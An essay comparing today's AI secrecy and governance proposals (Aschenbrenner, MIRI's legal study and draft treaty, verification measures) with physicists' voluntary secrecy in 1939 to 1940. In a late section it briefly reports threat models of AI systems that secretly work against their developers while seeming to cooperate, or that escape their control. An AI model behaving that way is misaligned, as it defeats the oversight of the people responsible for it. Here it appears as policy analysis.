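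The two purposes conflict once a country has a lead, because each month it spends on safety shortens that lead by a month. A government that guards its secrets to win may not want to give up any of its lead for safety work. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the German threat disappeared. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs some assurance that the leading country would stop to do the safety work. Secrecy cannot provide that assurance, and it may make it harder for outsiders to check whether the country has stopped.

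In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI examine a scenario, based partly on Aschenbrenner's writing, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. They judge that such a project would do well at keeping the technology from terrorists but would carry high risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of the AI itself. They prefer an international halt. Someone who thought AI would be easy to control could reasonably rank the scenarios differently.

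They still see a use for secrecy, and include the protection of algorithmic secrets among the research topics for a halt because methods that have already spread are hard to restrict. They also describe a scenario in which governments restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Security would then have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see how far each project had got. Aschenbrenner's secure rooms would make this arrangement impossible if they worked as well as he hoped.

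### The obstacle of prior restraint

The Constitution limits the American government's power to stop people from publishing AI methods. Mark and Scher consider whether the government could classify AI research as it classifies nuclear research. They mention that nuclear secrecy began with physicists censoring themselves, before the Manhattan Project made it government policy, but they use the Atomic Energy Act as their precedent. They say that scientists feared a Nazi bomb "in the decades leading to World War II", which cannot be right, because fission was discovered less than a year before the war. Szilard's example shows that scientists once thought their own results too dangerous to publish, but it sets no legal precedent, because no law required the physicists of 1940 to withhold their work.

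The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government order forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study. Classification alone did not stop the newspaper, so the government had to ask the courts to do it, and the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher take from the case the test that the government may block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

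Only one court has directly considered information that the law makes secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, reasoning that the right to speak means little to people the bomb has killed. Then, as in 1939, the secret came out through another publisher. A newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the question.

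The government would probably find it harder to meet the test for AI research than it did for the hydrogen bomb. It could point to the destruction nuclear weapons had already caused, but Mark and Scher noted in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They concluded that a classification scheme might depend on persuading a court that the danger from uncontrolled AI was direct and immediate.

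The results that Szilard and his friends withheld in 1940 would have failed the same test. Nobody had yet built a reactor, and even Turner thought his plutonium idea was speculative. Breit's committee could still act, because the First Amendment limits the government and does not require editors to publish anything. In the United States, voluntary restraint can therefore begin earlier than legal restraint, while the evidence is still weak. Mark and Scher do not draw this conclusion, but it is the best reason to take the voluntary stage seriously that can be drawn from their study.

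In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that the program was speech. The appeal court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which nobody can read as an expression of ideas. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of methods, though Aschenbrenner considered keeping the methods secret more urgent.

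A licensing system for releasing models would also have a better chance in court. Judges can accept one if the rules are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can appeal to a court and the government has to justify a refusal. But requiring a licence to release a finished model would do little to stop someone from publishing the idea behind it.

The constitutional obstacle matters less if nobody wants to publish. A company that keeps its own methods secret leaves the government no publication to restrain, and it can bind its employees by contract. The difficult case is a university researcher who finds the same method independently and wants credit for it, much as Joliot did. Classification would have to restrain such researchers to achieve more than the companies' own secrecy already does.

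Prosecuting a leaker may force the government to reveal more of the secret at trial, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. When they do go to court, they tend to avoid using the Atomic Energy Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008, had given an Israeli agent documents that included restricted nuclear data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead of a violation of that act.

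### Proposals to stop the research itself

Aaron Scher, who worked on the legal study, also helped to write a much more ambitious proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The halt is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, which is much like Rabi's reply when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent.

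The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and place runs above 10²² under supervision. Inspectors would monitor every group of more than 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, or the equivalent. But a limit on computing loses its effect over time if people keep improving training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same result would take one eighty-first of the computing, and the 16 chips could produce it in nine days.

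Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size could undermine the treaty before governments could lower the limits. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train models across many small sites, which would be harder for inspectors to find. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

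This goes much further than Szilard did. He asked physicists only to hold back publication, while the draft treaty would stop the work. It would also include the main rival, whereas Szilard's scheme existed to keep Germany out. The proposals are easy to confuse because all of them restrict scientific knowledge:

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Whom it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
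| Szilard's scheme, 1939 to 1940 | Publication | Authors and journal editors | Germany |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Access to methods and weights | Companies with the American government | China and other hostile states |
| Classification, as Mark and Scher describe it | Publication and sharing of dangerous research | The American government, through the courts | Rival states and malicious groups |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The research itself | A coalition led by the United States and China | Everyone, including the members |

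As precedents for their proposed ban on research, Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act, export controls and a law that lets the American government keep patent applications secret. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may accept limits voluntarily. They do not cite the physicists of 1940. Asilomar is the better match for a research ban, because the biologists agreed to stop doing certain experiments, while the physicists only stopped publishing their results.

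The draft would also require each country to set up a secure way for researchers to report prohibited results they found by accident. This would have helped Turner, who had to ask a friend, but not McMillan and Abelson, since researchers can report only what they recognise as dangerous. For such cases, the draft relies on an agency that would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them what to look out for.

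A treaty between the United States and China would need much better evidence of compliance than Joliot had in 1939. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 measures that might provide or support such evidence. Some are old, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections. Others use AI, for example to read a company's code and report violations without revealing trade secrets to inspectors. The paper also proposes that reviewers check certain papers before publication, much as Breit's committee did. It does not mention Szilard and, like the treaty, takes its precedent for secret research from the Atomic Energy Act.

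Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading language models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and no known technique could reliably find every such group of chips. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, and larger tests are easier to detect, so secret researchers might not know which of their discoveries were useful. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce total effort on such research to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

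He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research themselves. Governments could then no longer rely on watching a limited number of experts. Rudolf Peierls could judge the German project partly from university lecture lists, which showed where its physicists were teaching, but this method would not detect copies of an AI researcher.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China had the political will for such a treaty in 2025, and propose building up to it in stages. Their draft shows what a lasting ban would require if research could be dangerous even without publication. Enforcement would have to reach far into ordinary scientific life, with interviews, records of where people worked and possibly prison sentences. Scher and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian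 rule than the treaty would, because perhaps ten people or fewer could end up controlling the superintelligence.

### What AI companies withhold, and why

The leading AI companies ended open publication without any of these laws or treaties. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nearly everything had been public until a couple of years earlier, but that the main laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances. Some of their knowledge still gets out through employees and publicly available models. Scher suggests that if the companies stopped both publishing and leaking, others would have to rely on the open-source community, which he estimates is perhaps several months behind the companies.

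Companies also use systems that the public has not seen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments and the public learn about these systems only when a company chooses to tell them. Public release lets outsiders find faults and complain about them, but a company may use an internal system for months without such scrutiny, and may also use it to help build its next system.

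Most of this secrecy makes commercial sense, because an AI company gains an advantage by hiding a good method from competitors. Szilard, by contrast, had to look for ways to compensate physicists for keeping quiet. The physicists gave something up, which is some evidence that they meant what they said about the danger. A company gives up nothing by hiding a profitable method, so its secrecy isn't evidence that its stated reasons are sincere.

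How a company protects a secret may be better evidence of its motives. A company that thought a method was dangerous in the wrong hands would want to keep it from spies as well as competitors, and would accept some inconvenience to do so. Aschenbrenner complained that most of the leading American laboratories refused even basic precautions that required any sacrifice. That suggests their motive for secrecy was commercial, at least in 2024. But this is one former insider's account, and companies may have both motives at once.

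Holding back a finished product is different, because the company loses sales. The closest case described earlier is GPT-2, which was not yet a commercial product and had been replicated by other groups within six months. Recent estimates of how quickly rivals catch up are similar. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate covers the overall gap, and a single withheld method could stay secret for a longer or shorter time.

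A gap of six months is also much smaller than Aschenbrenner had expected. He thought American laboratories would be years ahead by default if they could protect their secrets. This is consistent with his warning about leaks but does not confirm it, since Chinese researchers could have found the methods themselves or learned them from published work.

24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Pioneer Admits* (2026) reported that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks had led to emergency responses from intelligence agencies in 2026. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio saw this as a sign of how much power a few companies were acquiring. Fortune (2026) reported that he called for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration and for clearer duties on companies not to harm other countries' infrastructure. Secrecy about how Anthropic had built Mythos would not have met either demand.

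### The danger of hidden systems

Bengio had already objected to private development inside AI companies, which he and Stix called a serious threat to society in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes in more detail how companies could use their most capable systems to automate AI research long before the public knew they existed. Nothing governed this use at the time. The report describes two main threats: a system might secretly work against its developers while appearing to cooperate, or a small group of people might use one to seize power from an elected government.

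Secrecy can make both threats worse. Szilard wanted to keep knowledge from people who might use it to do harm, which makes sense when the danger comes from outside. But secrecy does not prevent a company's own mistakes. If the danger is that a system will escape its developers' control, the people most likely to cause a disaster already have the secret, and secrecy shuts out outsiders who might have noticed the mistake.

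But a company can keep its training methods secret while disclosing that a system exists and what it can do, and letting independent experts test it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends limits on who may use internal systems, warning signs that would trigger further precautions, and a dedicated team to oversee them, none of which requires publishing an algorithm. Breit's committee made a similar distinction in 1940 when it kept papers from the public but sent them to people who could check them. Unless Aschenbrenner's sealed laboratories let outside inspectors in, the objection is therefore much stronger against them than against withholding a method from a journal.

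Bengio wants safeguards similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Arms control depends on inspectors and on countries declaring what they have, so this position is consistent with his criticism of hidden systems. People who cite the nuclear precedent may mean either the inspections or the secrecy, and these can lead to opposite policies.

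### Objections to the nuclear comparison

By 2026 American officials were using the comparison mainly to call for faster AI development. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A commission advising Congress had already recommended a similar national programme to develop advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy, but she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can likewise decide alone to release a system that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse what the company has released. Guarding the design does not contain the danger in the same way, because an AI company wants the public to use its product, whereas a government keeps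 its bombs away from the public.

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort such stories offer. He argues in *Against historic normalization* that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to choose episodes that ended well. The world survived the nuclear arms race, so comparing AI to it suggests that the world will survive AI too. Aschenbrenner's graphite story is more alarming in tone, but it also ends well, with scientists keeping a secret just in time and Hitler never getting the bomb. The story would be less comforting if it continued to 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb it had copied from the Americans.

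Tooze also stresses how differently the two technologies began. In a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"), he writes that AI's threat is new because it came out of private business, from the same commercial thinking as search engines and advertising. Bengio similarly said, in the interview that 24/7 Wall St. reported, that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, brings "massive financial incentives" to go faster. Profit encourages companies to hide their methods but discourages them from delaying a product or paying for better security, so a policy that relied on their goodwill would probably produce much more secrecy than restraint.

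Many more people are also involved now. By late March 1939, perhaps five teams could measure the neutrons from fission, and Szilard could write to most of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. A personal campaign like Szilard's could still reach the few hundred critical staff, or at least the handful of executives who employ them, but not everyone who might eventually rediscover what those staff know.

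Many capable models are also free to download. The physicists could withhold a measurement because nobody else had it, and even a published measurement took uranium, graphite and years of work to use. Someone who downloads a model can run it immediately and build on it, and the developer cannot take it back. Secrecy can therefore cover only what has not been released, and it has to begin before anyone is sure the next model will be dangerous.

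American physicists accepted censorship in June 1940 because they feared Germany, five years before the first atomic explosion. AI researchers agree much less about the danger. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of those who answered put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Censoring the physics journals had required nearly everyone to cooperate. AI researchers also live in rival countries. Fear of China might persuade many Americans to keep secrets, as fear of Germany did, but it would make the treaty with China harder to reach.

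### Hatz's reply

Hatz lists many of the same differences in her review of 43 works. AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the risks. She replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can give people precise terms for thinking about rivalry, and it can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. It can also show which measures that succeeded with uranium would fail with software, and why.

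Inspection is her clearest example. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear materials, which are physical and hard to move unnoticed. Several of the works she reviews examine where the comparison with AI fails. They conclude that an agency for AI could not track software in the same way, and so propose monitoring chips.

Since AI companies already profit from keeping their methods secret, anyone adapting Szilard's scheme to AI would do better to reward actions that now cost companies money, such as delaying a dangerous product or letting inspectors see an internal system.

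Hatz's reply does not justify every use of the case. Aschenbrenner infers from one measurement in 1940 that guarding secrets could decide the competition with China, which requires the two situations to be alike in the ways that matter. Hatz's review is also not a fair test of how often nuclear comparisons mislead people, because it included only works that used nuclear history to draw insights for AI. Writers who had looked at that history and found nothing useful would mostly be missing.

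Hatz notes that earlier studies, such as Grace's, compared AI to the first years of nuclear physics, while more recent ones tend to look at treaties, inspections and reactor regulation. She suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers have finished studying the previous one. The MIRI proposals of 2025 and 2026 fit this trend, borrowing much more from the Atomic Energy Act and arms inspections than from the physicists' voluntary secrecy.
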